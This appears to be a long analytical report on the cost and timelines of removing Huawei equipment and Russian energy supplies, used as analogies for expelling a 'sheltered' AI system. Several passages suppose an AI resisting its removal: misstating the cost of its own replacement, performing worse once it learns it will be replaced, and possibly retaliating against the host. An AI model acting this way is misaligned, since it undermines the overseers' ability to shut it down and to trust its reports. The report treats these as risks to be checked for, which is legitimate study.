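The telecom comparison holds for recertification, since a new base station and a new AI model both have to pass safety and security checks before they take over anything important. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on military networks, calls the swap itself simple. But the replacement still needed security approval, and a former Pentagon official said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites an estimate of at least three months for removing Claude, partly because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed in and check that the new models worked as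 expected. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) explains that such checks are slow because a prompt written for one model may work badly with another, so a fair test requires a new prompt first.

Replacing an AI model, like replacing a telecom supplier, also means retraining the people who use it. Over months of use, they learn which of the model's answers need a second look. After a change, the former official warned, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Either replacement can also interrupt service, and a failed tax payment does the same damage whatever the cause.

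Removing an AI wastes little hardware, because the servers can run something else. A slow phase-out saves a telecom operator money by letting it use equipment until it wears out, but a host that delays removing an AI gains only time for testing and training. If those take a year, a seven-year deadline leaves the AI in place six years longer than necessary and saves almost no money.

Commercial AI has a different kind of replacement cycle. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* describes customers being forced to change models roughly every 12 months. Because they must retest everything anyway, they can switch suppliers at that point for little extra cost, much as the Danish operators did when they moved to 5G. There might never be such an opportunity with a sheltered AI, because a developer that wants it shut down will not release new versions.

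The competitive market doesn't carry over either, so Europe's experience with Russian nuclear fuel is a better guide to removal without a ready substitute.

### What would show that the comparison misleads

The telecom model would be too pessimistic if several large public agencies replaced AI agents in live functions within a few weeks with no measurable loss of service, particularly if they had used the agents for years. It would be too optimistic if agencies with a good replacement ready still failed to make the switch because nobody could say exactly what the old system had been doing. Agencies could also compare an AI's estimate of the cost of its own removal with the actual cost, and its performance before and after it learned it would be replaced. A consistent gap in either comparison would suggest a problem that telecom buyers never faced.

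The telecom bills could undermine the comparison. If nine tenths of the money went on new antennas and base stations, only the remaining tenth, spent on testing, training and keeping the service going, would be relevant to an AI. The bills would be a much better guide if the crews, delays and lost coverage cost as much as the equipment.

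## What removing Huawei equipment cost in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments both turned against Huawei equipment in 2020, and removing it has since led to many bills and missed deadlines. The United States had little of it because the largest American carriers mostly stayed away from Huawei, particularly after the House Intelligence Committee warned against the company in 2012. Huawei's American customers were mainly small rural carriers that liked its prices. Britain had much more of the equipment because BT had been buying from Huawei since 2005.

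### An American bill that tripled

The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which became law in March 2020, required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, to reimburse small carriers for removing and replacing Huawei equipment. The programme also covers ZTE, a smaller Chinese vendor.

In September 2020 the FCC published a first estimate of the cost of replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment. Fifty-two carriers put the total at $1.837 billion, of which the FCC expected at least $1.62 billion to qualify for reimbursement (tlp.law, *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment*, 2020). Congress provided $1.9 billion that December, enough to cover the estimate. The carriers then applied for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC approved estimates of $4.98 billion, about three times what it had expected to reimburse.

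The first count was too low partly because the FCC had asked too few companies. It had questioned only carriers eligible for federal subsidies and their affiliates (FCC, 2021), and its staff warned that some eligible companies might not have answered, according to Law Street Media's *FCC Analyzes Cost of Removing Huawei and ZTE from US Networks*. Congress then opened the programme to more companies than it had in effect budgeted for. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2019 Act covered providers with up to 2 million customers, and the law that supplied the money extended eligibility further. The limit in the FCC rules is now 10 million. The eventual recipients include a Texas school district, a university in Michigan and Gogo, which connects aircraft to the internet.

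The carriers' incentives had also changed. In 2020 they were answering a survey, but in their later applications the estimates determined how much money they could receive, so they had a strong reason to include every cost. The FCC's totals don't show how much of the increase came from this change and how much came from the wider eligibility.

The approved estimates exceeded the budget by 3.08 billion dollars. The FCC prioritized recipients with 2 million customers or fewer and gave each of them 39.5% of its approved costs, according to the FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). Its rules allowed recipients a year from approval, in July 2022, to obtain a first payment and another year to finish, so without extensions the work would have ended by about the middle of 2024. But a carrier with only 39.5% of the money it needed had good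 reason to delay the rest of the work.

In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and the FCC did so in March 2025. It then raised funding for the smaller recipients to 100% of their approved costs and gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish removing the equipment.

For nearly three years, the US removal programme lacked most of the money it needed. Removing the equipment protects the whole country from spying, but rural carriers would have had to pay for most of the work themselves. The cost of expelling an AI might similarly fall on a few hospital groups.

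### What the programme had achieved by 2026

By 15 June 2026, recipients had certified that the work was complete for 53 of the 126 applications from smaller providers, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Six months earlier the number was 13, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Seventh Report* (2025). The increase overstates the pace of the work, because some carriers had certified completion before the extra money arrived, did more work with it, and had to certify again.

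The 42% completion figure is also a share of applications, not of companies or towers. Viaero, a rural carrier based in Colorado, has 22 of the 126 applications, so the total could jump by 17 percentage points when that one company finishes. Carriers certify completion themselves, and only 12 applications had gone through the FCC's full closing process.

By 29 May 2026, three weeks after the general deadline, the FCC had approved claims worth $1.49 billion, or 30% of the approved estimates. This was less than Congress had provided in 2020, so the claims had not used up the original budget, although dividing it among the carriers had left each of them short.

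More claims are coming. Recipients have 120 days after their deadline to submit them and can ask for another 120. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs Incurred After Removal* (2026) says the programme will also pay for administrative work done in that period. But approved claims grew by only 158 million dollars in the six months to the end of May, and at that rate the remaining 3.5 billion would take 11 years to approve. Either claims will arrive much faster, or the final cost will be well below 4.98 billion. The FCC's next report to Congress, due in December 2026, should make this clearer.

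The reports don't give the number of customers on the affected networks, so they give no cost per customer. They also don't include the cost of any service that customers lost during the change.

### Parts, crews and weather

Once the money arrived, equipment shortages became the most common complaint. In the status updates summarised in the June report, about 35% of recipients reported trouble obtaining replacement equipment, up from 17% in December. About 15% reported a shortage of workers, another 15% reported problems with weather, and 11% reported problems with permits or site access.

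These percentages come from 80 updates by recipients who had not finished, so they leave out the easier projects, which were already complete. These recipients also knew that the FCC grants extensions only for delays beyond a carrier's control, so they had a reason to emphasize problems with suppliers and storms.

The order of 1 May 2026, in which the FCC granted a batch of extensions, describes some of these problems in detail:

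- Advantage Cellular was waiting for its last three pieces of equipment, which a shortage of memory chips had delayed several times.
- Northern Michigan University needed steel for three towers, and every other vendor it tried offered a later date.
- Viaero could not get power units quickly because data centres for AI were buying them, and it was competing with larger carriers for tower crews. A crew can't start at a site until every part is there, so one late part can hold up several sites.
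- Pine Telephone began installing a router that its vendor had chosen and found that it didn't work with the rest of the network.

The FCC refused two requests for more time in March 2026, but it has granted many others. It granted 26 extensions in May (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026) and four in June (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). Four companies received a further extension in September, one of them until March 2027 (Neenan, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, 2026). One of the four blamed a ransomware attack. In October the FCC approved 14 more requests (Mathur-Ashton, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*, 2026). In total, it granted 48 extensions in under six months, several of them to companies that had already had one.

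Some of the unfinished projects no longer involve any Huawei equipment. Advantage and Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had both removed all of their Chinese equipment by the time they asked for extensions, though Nemont still had to install and test replacements. The certified total therefore understates how far the security risk has fallen.

Most of these delays would not affect a host replacing an AI, because the host would not have to build towers or wait for snow to clear. The exception is Gogo, which told the FCC that it cannot run its old and new networks at the same time and so has to switch the whole country at once. It must first validate the new software, test it in flight and get it certified by the aviation regulator, and its vendor was many months late delivering the final version. A host would be in a similar position if two AI systems could not safely control the same power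 grid together. It could not move one region at a time, and the quality of the replacement software would determine when it could switch.

### Britain's cap and then its ban

BT first chose Huawei to help modernise its national fixed-line network. It acquired much more Huawei equipment in 2016, when it bought the mobile operator EE.

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to let operators keep some Huawei equipment. They had three years to remove it from the core of their networks and to reduce it to 35% of the equipment at the edge, meaning antennas, base stations and local fibre connections. BT expected the decision to cost it 500 million pounds over five years, a sum that suggests its share of Huawei equipment was above the cap.

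The policy lasted less than six months. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer vouch for the products Huawei would make with other parts. On 14 July the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. TechRadar's *BT starts ripping out Huawei 5G kit in the UK* attributes the reversal to American pressure. The two explanations are compatible, since the American restrictions were themselves a form of pressure.

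Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament he expected the ban on purchases to delay 5G by a year and cost up to 500 million pounds, and removing the existing equipment to add hundreds of millions more. Including the January limits, he expected a total delay of two to three years and a total cost of up to 2 billion pounds. In terms of the condition L > R, the government now judged L to be higher, so it accepted a higher R.

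The operators had argued mainly about time. Howard Watson, then BT's technology chief, told a parliamentary committee that month that complete removal within three years would cause blackouts for mobile customers across the country. Philip Jansen, the chief executive, said BT would ideally have seven years and could probably manage in five, and the government gave it seven and a half.

BT then said that it could meet the full ban within the 500 million pounds it had already announced for the cap, a figure TechRadar repeats in its account of the first removals. BT had to remove more equipment for the same money, but it had more than twice as long to do it. This is good evidence that the cost of removal depends on the deadline, although it comes from BT's forecast, not its accounts.

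### How BT missed one deadline and beat another

BT said in 2018, before any government order, that it was removing Huawei equipment from the core of EE's network and expected to finish within two years. The government later set a deadline of January 2023. According to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*, the government extended this to 31 December 2023 after the industry objected that the original date was unrealistic, and BT missed the new date as well.

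BT narrowly missed the deadline. Mobile World Live's *BT set to complete Huawei removal by end March* reports that BT had done almost 99% of the work by then. The remaining equipment carried no traffic, but BT used it to manage customers' data bundles and was still building a replacement platform. It expected to finish by the end of March 2024, more than five years after its original announcement.

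The work on masts was much larger. BT started in Hull, and an early ISPreview report counted 130 mobile sites done and another 12,000 to go. To finish by the end of 2027, BT would have to complete nearly 150 sites a month. According to ISPreview's *BT Miss Deadline to Remove All Huawei Kit from UK Core Network* (2024), BT said it had met the July 2023 interim targets for both the number of sites and the traffic they carried. In The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit*, BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, said that by March 2026 Huawei equipment was gone from the company's 5G radio network and largely gone from 4G. If that is right, BT finished the 5G part well over a year early.

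BT was late replacing a few core systems but early with thousands of masts. This is plausibly because changing a mast is repetitive work with standard equipment, and crews get faster with practice, while the system for data bundles had to be built for BT's own tariffs and customer records. A host's AI would probably have many functions that also need custom replacements, and the last few could delay its removal long after the main work was finished.

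Customers may also have had worse service. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports industry analysis linking London's weak 5G performance to the removal work, which has taken longer than the industry expected. The analysis comes from a connectivity specialist, not a controlled comparison, and London's 5G could be slow for other reasons. McCall says that Ericsson and Nokia have improved a great deal since they took over, so any loss of quality from changing vendor may have been temporary.

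### Embedding time and removal time

The table compares the two countries. The dates when carriers first bought from Huawei are approximate, and all the British costs are forecasts from 2020.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding before the order | About ten years at many rural carriers | 15 years at BT, but only 14 months for its 5G service |
| Share of the network | Small nationally, often large within a rural carrier | Above the 35% cap at BT |
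| Cost | 4.98 billion dollars in approved estimates, 1.49 billion in approved claims | Up to 2 billion pounds for all operators, including 500 million for BT |
| First full deadline | About mid-2024 | End of 2027 for 5G, January 2023 for the core |
| Time from order to completion | Over six years, with 42% of smaller providers' applications complete | Under six years for BT's 5G radio network, about four for its core |

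BT had used Huawei for 15 years when the ban came, and it got seven and a half years to comply. Comparing the two periods may understate how long it takes to remove a supplier, because the order left out much of the oldest equipment. According to Telecoms Tech News, BT did not expect to have to replace its existing street cabinets, because fibre was already making them obsolete.

For 5G alone, removing Huawei's equipment took longer than installing it. BT launched its 5G service in May 2019, 14 months before the ban, and took more than five years to remove Huawei from it. This was partly because early 5G relied on the 4G equipment at the same site, some of it much older, so engineers generally had to replace both. They also had to keep the network working for millions of customers, which had not been a concern when they installed the first 5G antennas.

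Removing the equipment therefore took about half as long as embedding it by one measure and more than four times as long by another, so neither ratio is a reliable rule for planning. Removal time varied less, and most of this work took roughly four to seven years whether the equipment was new or old. The number of sites and the supply of crews, parts and money probably explain removal time better than the age of the vendor relationship does.

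This range partly reflects the deadlines and funding that governments provided. Jansen thought five years was possible, and BT may have worked more slowly because it had more time. American carriers waited nearly three years for the rest of the money. Neither country's experience shows how quickly a government could remove a supplier in an emergency if it provided full funding and was willing to accept blackouts.

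### Whether the price rises with the supplier's share

The American estimate is about twice the British one of 2 billion pounds, or about 2.5 billion dollars at mid-2020 exchange rates, even though Huawei had a much smaller share of American networks. The cost per resident is about 15 dollars in the United States and 37 dollars in Britain. The American figure still seems high, since most people there never used a Huawei network.

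The American and British figures do not show that removal gets cheaper as a supplier's share grows, because the two governments counted different things. The FCC reimburses the whole cost of removal and replacement, including legal fees and staff time. The British figure is closer to the extra cost of changing plans, since operators would have spent much of the money on 5G anyway. In the worked example of a 4-billion-dollar fleet with a three-year deadline, switching between these two ways of counting changed the price by a factor of five, which is more than enough to account for the higher American cost.

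Geography also matters. Many of the American sites are remote, and some carriers need permits to work on federal land.

A comparison within Britain avoids some of these problems because the same minister added up the cost of both steps. If the full ban accounted for somewhat under £1 billion of his £2 billion total, the January limits accounted for a little over £1 billion. Going from the cap to zero would then have cost no more than getting down to the cap, so these figures show no jump in price as removal becomes complete. But they are rough upper estimates, and operators had about five more years for the second step than for the first. The extra time could easily have lowered costs enough to hide a steeper price for removing the last third.

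The American experience suggests one way that a larger Huawei share could raise the cost of removal more than proportionally. Small carriers struggled to find tower crews because bigger carriers and federal broadband programmes needed them too. If Huawei had supplied a third of all American networks, every large carrier would have been looking for crews and antennas at once, and the price of both would surely have risen.

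Two countries that counted costs differently and set different deadlines are not enough to establish how steep that increase would be. Both could also buy from Ericsson and Nokia instead, and Huawei did not supply most of the national radio network in either country, whereas it did supply most of Germany's 5G radio network.

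## How the European Union loosened its removal deadline

Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei had supplied 59% of the 5G radio equipment in Germany, the most populous country in the European Union (EU). In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a law that would give mobile operators across the EU 36 months to remove such equipment from key parts of their networks. By late September national governments had deleted that deadline from their draft of the law, and in November they dropped a plan to designate whole countries as security risks.

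Governments objected to the proposal for several reasons, and the cost of replacement was only one of them. The loosened deadline may therefore be weaker evidence for the hollow-threat view than it appears, even though Europe has its own substitutes in Ericsson and Nokia.

### A voluntary toolbox and a German compromise

In January 2020 the EU adopted a "toolbox" for 5G security. It advised governments to assess the risk of each supplier, restrict risky ones in critical parts of the network, protect the systems that manage the network, and avoid depending on a single vendor. Governments could choose how far to follow it.

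РБК-Україна, a Ukrainian news site, describes four different approaches among EU member states. Germany negotiated dates with its operators. France requires a permit for particular models and versions of 5G equipment, valid for up to eight years. Sweden wrote security conditions into its frequency licences, and Italy reviews individual contracts and can veto them. The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that some countries' restrictions covered only the core network, while others' also covered parts of the radio network.

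РБК-Україна attributes the variety to differences in law and network design. Free Malaysia Today's *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei* (2026) gives a simpler reason for some of it: certain countries left the equipment in place because replacing it was expensive. Both explanations can be right, since a government worried about the cost will probably choose a lenient legal instrument. For example, a French permit that ran for the full eight years would last as long as the equipment in the earlier worked example, so nobody would have to replace anything early.

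Germany's government reached its agreement with the operators in 2024 and confirmed the dates to parliament in April 2026. Operators must stop using critical components from the suppliers concerned in the 5G core by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, they must replace the critical functions of those suppliers' management systems, the software operators use to configure and monitor their radio and transport networks. The second deadline doesn't cover every antenna and base station, so much of Huawei's radio equipment could still be in use in 2030.

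The compromise is cheap because operators keep the most expensive part of the network, and it probably removes the easiest way to disrupt the whole network at once. But it also makes complete removal less likely. Suppose that replacing the remaining radio equipment would cost 5 billion euros and that the government expects keeping it to cause 4 billion in harm. New management software that cuts the expected harm to 1 billion is worth buying for half a billion. But it also raises the largest concession the supplier could extract, R − h, from 1 billion to 4 billion, because the government has less reason to expel the supplier. A host that monitored its AI well would face the same trade-off.

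Germany may finish the job when the technology changes, since it has banned Chinese components from future 6G networks.

### The Commission's 36 months

The proposal of 20 January 2026 was a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and it would have turned the toolbox's advice into a duty. Cullen International, a research firm that follows regulation, and Free Malaysia Today describe how it would work:

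1. The Commission or at least three governments start a formal risk assessment.
2. The Commission designates a country as a cybersecurity concern.
3. It can then list suppliers established in that country, or owned or controlled from it, as high-risk suppliers.
4. Mobile operators have 36 months from the listing to remove those suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, such as the core.
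5. An operator that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 7% of its annual turnover.

The same duty would apply to fixed and satellite networks, but the Commission left their deadlines to be set later. Designation as high-risk would also exclude suppliers from EU funding, standard-setting and public procurement, according to the law firm Jones Day's analysis on Mondaq, *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence*. The European Commission says certification bodies would be unable to approve high-risk suppliers' products for mobile networks.

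The 36 months would start when the Commission published the list, so the deadline was less abrupt than it sounds. If the law had passed at the end of 2026 and the list had taken another year, operators would have had until the end of 2030, almost 11 years after the toolbox. Equipment that lasts eight years and was already in use at the end of 2022 would have worn out by then. Operators would have had to remove early only the mobile equipment they bought after 2022, when they already knew that governments distrusted Huawei. This argument is weaker for fixed-line equipment, which can last longer.

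The fine might also have been too small. An operator with a turnover of 1 billion euros would pay at most 70 million. Drei, one of Austria's three large mobile operators, says that replacing equipment at several thousand sites would cost several hundred million (Xinhua, *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026). Unless regulators could fine it repeatedly, an operator in that position might prefer to pay the fine and keep the equipment.

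### A deadline that depends on how embedded the supplier is

Operators objected to the cost and the speed. Magenta Telekom, another of the Austrian companies, told Xinhua that replacement would be technically complex and take many years. Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency with an interest in such complaints, but European operators also made them to their own governments. In September, Timotheus Höttges, the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, and 16 other industry leaders warned in a joint letter that replacement could cost up to 40 billion euros and use up money needed for fibre, 5G and 6G.

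The governments' draft of 22 September contained no fixed deadline. According to CNA's *European telcos may get more time to phase out high-risk suppliers*, which carries a Reuters report, the time allowed would instead depend on the level of risk, how long products and infrastructure last, when operators normally replace them, whether they work with other equipment, and whether suitable alternatives are available.

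All of these except the level of risk are reasons to give a more embedded supplier more time. An operator would have a good case for a late date if its Huawei equipment was new or if its other systems worked only with Huawei's. Unless the law also banned new purchases, an operator could postpone its deadline by buying more of the equipment it was supposed to remove.

The flexible deadline is also a weaker commitment. A fixed date in EU law would have bound governments in the way Schelling described, because no single government can amend EU law. If the date depends on circumstances, a government can postpone removal and still claim to be applying the law, so the penalty for backing down, K in the earlier formula, is close to zero.

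Such a rule would work even less well against a sheltered AI. Software doesn't wear out, and if no other system could do the work, there would be no suitable alternative for the foreseeable future. A host that adopted the European criteria would in effect be promising to expel the AI only once the host no longer needed it.

### Why the estimates range from 3.5 billion to 368 billion

Governments had several estimates of the cost of removal to choose from. Huang (2026), in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*, compares the Commission's estimate with one from GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association. The consultancy KPMG produced a far higher estimate for the China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, which represents Chinese companies. The table also includes the two competing forecasts from 2019.

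| Estimate | Who commissioned it | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2026 | The Commission itself | Mobile networks, over a three-year transition | 10 to 13 billion euros |
| GSMA Intelligence, 2026 | Seven European operator groups | Mobile, transport and fixed networks | 30 to 40 billion euros, with 35 billion as the central figure |
| KPMG, 2026 | China Chamber of Commerce to the EU | 18 critical sectors | 367.8 billion euros |
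| Strand Consult, 2019 | Its own study | Chinese mobile equipment not yet due for replacement | 3.5 billion dollars |
| GSMA, 2019 | The operators' association | Building 5G without Chinese vendors | 55 billion euros |

The operators' 2026 estimate is about three times the Commission's, and roughly two thirds of the gap is there because the operators counted more kinds of network. GSMA Intelligence attributes 16 to 22 billion euros to mobile networks, 9 to 12 billion to the transport networks that carry traffic between sites, and 5 billion to fixed broadband. The Commission counted only mobile networks, at 3.4 to 4.3 billion a year for three years. For mobile networks alone, the operators' figure is about 1.6 times the Commission's.

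Some of the remaining difference may come from the sample. GSMA Intelligence used internal data from the seven groups, which have nearly half of the EU's mobile connections, and extrapolated to the rest. Two of the seven, Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone, rely heavily on Huawei in some countries. If the extrapolation didn't correct for that, the total is too high. Like other operators, the seven also have a reason to exaggerate.

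Much of the 35 billion would be ordinary spending that operators have to make eventually. If replacing the whole fleet would cost 35 billion, a three-year deadline would waste about 7 billion of that, at the 20% rate from the earlier worked example. Strand Consult's low figure also relies on the reasoning that operators replace equipment in the normal course of business.

KPMG's estimate is ten times the operators', mainly because it covers many more industries. The proposal's 18 sectors include electricity, water, medical devices and connected cars. Divided evenly, KPMG's 367.8 billion is about 20 billion per sector, which is less than GSMA Intelligence's figure for telecoms alone. These two estimates therefore don't show costs rising faster than the scope of removal, as the American analyst's warning about banning all Chinese technology suggested they would. The comparison is weak evidence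 because the two firms worked for different clients and may have counted different costs.

The dispute over cost has narrowed. In 2019 the high forecast for Europe was more than 15 times the low one, while the operators' and the Commission's estimates for mobile networks now differ by less than a factor of two. The industry's figure for those networks has fallen from 55 billion euros to about 19 billion. That comparison is rough, because the 2019 forecast included the higher prices that operators expected to pay once they had fewer vendors.

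Even so, ministers in 2026 had a better idea of the cost of removal than their predecessors, and it was lower than the industry had once predicted, but they still dropped the deadline. The operators' central estimate was about 78 euros per EU resident, and the Commission's was 26 euros. The Commission's figure is a little less than the 37 dollars per head forecast in Britain, which kept its deadline.

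### Retaliation as part of the price

In November, governments stopped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to TechCentral.ie, which relays a report by Politico. The rule could have applied to any country outside the EU, but everyone assumed it was about China.

China had given them reason to worry. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek account of the same reporting, reports that Beijing called the measure protectionism and promised to respond with "necessary measures". The Netherlands wrote in its comments on the draft that the EU should consider possible retaliation. A new dispute might also have endangered the agreement the EU had just reached with China to limit imports of Chinese electric cars.

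After Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, Ericsson's sales in mainland China fell sharply, and the company linked the loss to the Swedish decision. Chinese retaliation can therefore also hurt a company that a government needs to supply replacement equipment.

Retaliation is uncertain, so a government should weight the damage by its probability. Let B be every other part of the price of removal, p the chance of retaliation, and V the damage it would do. Then

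R = B + pV

Suppose that retaliation would cost the EU 20 billion euros, and that designating China as a threat raises the probability of retaliation from 20% to 60%. The designation then adds 8 billion euros to R, although it does not itself remove any antennas. If regulators can still exclude Huawei by name, giving up the designation saves most of that 8 billion and weakens security only slightly. Security is weaker because a designation could make it easier to exclude any company controlled from China, including new ones, whereas regulators must now make a case against each company separately.

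B and pV also fall on different people. Operators pay for new equipment, and a government can reimburse them, as the US government did. Retaliation would fall on exporters outside telecoms. In May a social media account linked to Chinese state television warned that China might respond to new European trade measures by targeting cosmetics, wine, meat and luxury goods. A government can hardly budget for compensation before it knows which industry China will choose. Until then, exporters in all of these industries have a reason to lobby against removal, as Hirschman predicted.

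The risk of foreign punishment applies poorly to a host sheltering an AI. No foreign government is likely to punish the host for expelling a system that other states want shut down, and some might reward it. The AI itself might retaliate, but presumably because the host was removing it, however the host described the removal. Of the EU's retreats, the loss of the deadline in September is more relevant to an AI.

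### Doubts about who should decide

Some governments objected to the proposal before the operators published their estimate in July. The Council of the European Union's *Progress report* (2026), dated 22 May, records that several had reservations about how the Commission would identify high-risk suppliers. Several also asked the Council's lawyers to check the proposal's legal basis. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reports that when ministers debated the proposal on 9 June, some called the exclusion of suppliers its most sensitive part.

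The governments opposing the deadline were concerned that national security is a matter for national governments. An adviser to the EU's highest court had recently taken the same view in the *Elisa Eesti* case, writing that the EU has no power to decide how its members protect their security. A government that holds this view would oppose a deadline set by the EU even if removal cost nothing.

Spain shows how hard it is to tell whether a government is motivated by sovereignty or cost. It supports the revision in principle but wants each government to decide which suppliers to exclude, according to News Ghana's *Spain Resists EU Power to Bar Chinese Tech Suppliers*. In 2025 it cancelled a fibre contract with Telefónica because of Huawei equipment, so it is willing to act against the company. Yet it has also given Chinese firms contracts for sensitive security infrastructure. A government that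 would rather not pay for removal has a reason to cite sovereignty instead, because it is a more dignified argument.

The operators' campaign seems to have had some effect, because the draft without a deadline came in the same month as their letter. But governments had been discussing the text since February, and some of them might have removed the deadline without the letter.

### Whether the threat is now hollow

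In early December 2026, the revised Cybersecurity Act was still a proposal. National governments and the European Parliament must agree on a text before it becomes law. According to Mondaq's analysis, a political agreement was possible by the end of the year. But when telecom ministers met on 1 December, they settled their position on mobile satellite services and discussed progress on two other digital laws, according to *Ministerstvo*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR. An agreement on the Cybersecurity Act this year looks unlikely.

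Arguably, the threat to Huawei is as strong as before. The EU would keep the power to ban or remove equipment from individual companies, and TechCentral.ie reports that it is still trying to get Huawei out of critical systems. In May the Commission recommended that governments exclude Huawei and ZTE from operators' networks. Germany's deadlines apply whatever happens to the EU law. Strand Consult, a critic of Huawei, has always said that removal is cheap when the phase-out follows normal replacement cycles. On this reading, governments have given up only two features that made the threat needlessly expensive.

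However, governments could already exclude individual suppliers, and some chose not to because of the cost. The January proposal's main addition was an obligation with a deadline. Without the deadline, Huawei's position in the more reluctant countries may not change much.

The most important provisions in the final law would be a ban on new purchases from the day the Commission lists a supplier and a deadline for removal, even a distant one. If the law had neither, operators could keep renewing their Huawei equipment, and the EU's power to exclude the company would have little effect on their networks.

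## When a substitute exists: Russian gas and Russian nuclear fuel in Europe

On 26 January 2026, six days after the European Commission proposed its deadline for telecom equipment, EU governments adopted fixed dates for ending imports of Russian gas. Hungary and Slovakia opposed the law but could not block it, according to High North News' *EU Approves Russian Gas Ban In Decisive Break with Moscow*. EU governments accepted a deadline for a fuel that heats homes and runs factories, but later deleted the one for Huawei.

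By then most Russian gas imports had already stopped. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell from 45% in 2021 to 12% in 2025, according to Commission figures in Fakti.bg's *EC rejects idea of returning Russian gas to Europe* (2026). TASS, the Russian state news agency, used EU data to calculate a share of 15% by value for the first two months of 2026 in *Russia ranks 4th in EU gas import value share in February* (2026). The EU has been much slower to give up Russian nuclear fuel, although it spends far less on it than on Russian gas.

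### Russia stopped the gas before Germany did

Germany, the most prominent case, bought about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which ships can carry from anywhere. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes how the supply ended.

Russia began holding gas back before it invaded Ukraine. In 2021 its state gas company, Gazprom, withheld almost 20% of the usual pipeline flow and kept Germany's largest storage site nearly empty. The price rose from under 20 euros per megawatt-hour to almost 150 by December. After the invasion in February 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. In June it cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40%. It later cut the flow to about 20%, then stopped it on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four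 weeks later.

The German government had considered stopping the imports itself in the spring but decided against it because it feared an economic catastrophe. This supports the hollow-threat view, at least for those months. The German case also can't show that the government would have accepted the cost of losing the supplier voluntarily, only what that cost was.

### Why the forecasts differed so much

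On 7 March 2022, economists including Rüdiger Bachmann and Benjamin Moll forecast that a sudden stop in Russian supplies would cost Germany 1 to 3% of its output in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called the economists' use of mathematical models irresponsible.

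The two sides disagreed mainly about how easily an economy can manage with less gas. Let g be the fraction of the usual gas that is still available, α the share of gas in national spending, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms and households can use something else. In the economists' simplest model, output as a fraction of its normal level is

Y = [α × g^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − α]^(σ/(σ−1))

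Gas was about 1% of German spending. If σ is zero, every product needs a fixed amount of gas, so a 20% cut in gas cuts output by 20%. If σ is just 0.05, the same shortage cuts output by 2.7%. Industry leaders were in effect assuming a σ of zero. Moll and colleagues concede that this assumption may be right for a single furnace, but a country can import the product the furnace used to make. BASF itself cut production of ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to make, at its main German plant and brought it in from elsewhere, including its own factory in the United States.

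The formula predicts far larger losses from bigger shortages. If Germany had 41% less gas and σ were still 0.05, output would fall by about a quarter.

In the nine months from July 2022, Russia's cuts removed gas equal to 41% of Germany's earlier consumption. Extra imports from other countries, led by Norway, replaced 34 of those 41 percentage points. Germany also had to refill its storage, so consumption fell by about 20%. The loss was manageable because other sellers replaced most of the gas and Germans saved much of the rest, though saving alone might not have been enough.

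### How far the outcome tests the forecasts

German output grew by almost 2% in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Industry used 26% less gas. Production fell by nearly 20% in energy-intensive industries but only slightly in the rest of industry, so the feared chain reaction through German factories did not happen.

This discredits the forecast of a 12% collapse, but it doesn't confirm the forecast of 1 to 3%. Both forecasts were relative to how Germany would have grown if it had kept its Russian gas, which nobody can observe. Tom Krebs, who had predicted one of the 12% losses, later estimated with Isabella Weber that the energy crisis cost Germany 4% of its output in a year. That is a third of his original figure and above the 1 to 3% range, though it covers the whole crisis and not only the cut-off. Geerolf, in *The “Baqaee-Farhi approach” and a Russian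 gas embargo*, had argued that the method behind the low forecast was biased towards small effects.

The forecasts were also about an immediate stop, whereas the supply fell over a whole summer. Moll and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the Russian gas that Germany took in between April and August 2022, about 100 terawatt-hours, from the roughly 160 it had in storage at the end of the winter. That would still have left about 60, a quarter of its storage capacity. Mild temperatures accounted for only 18 of the 142 terawatt-hours that Germany saved in 2022, so the weather doesn't explain this result.

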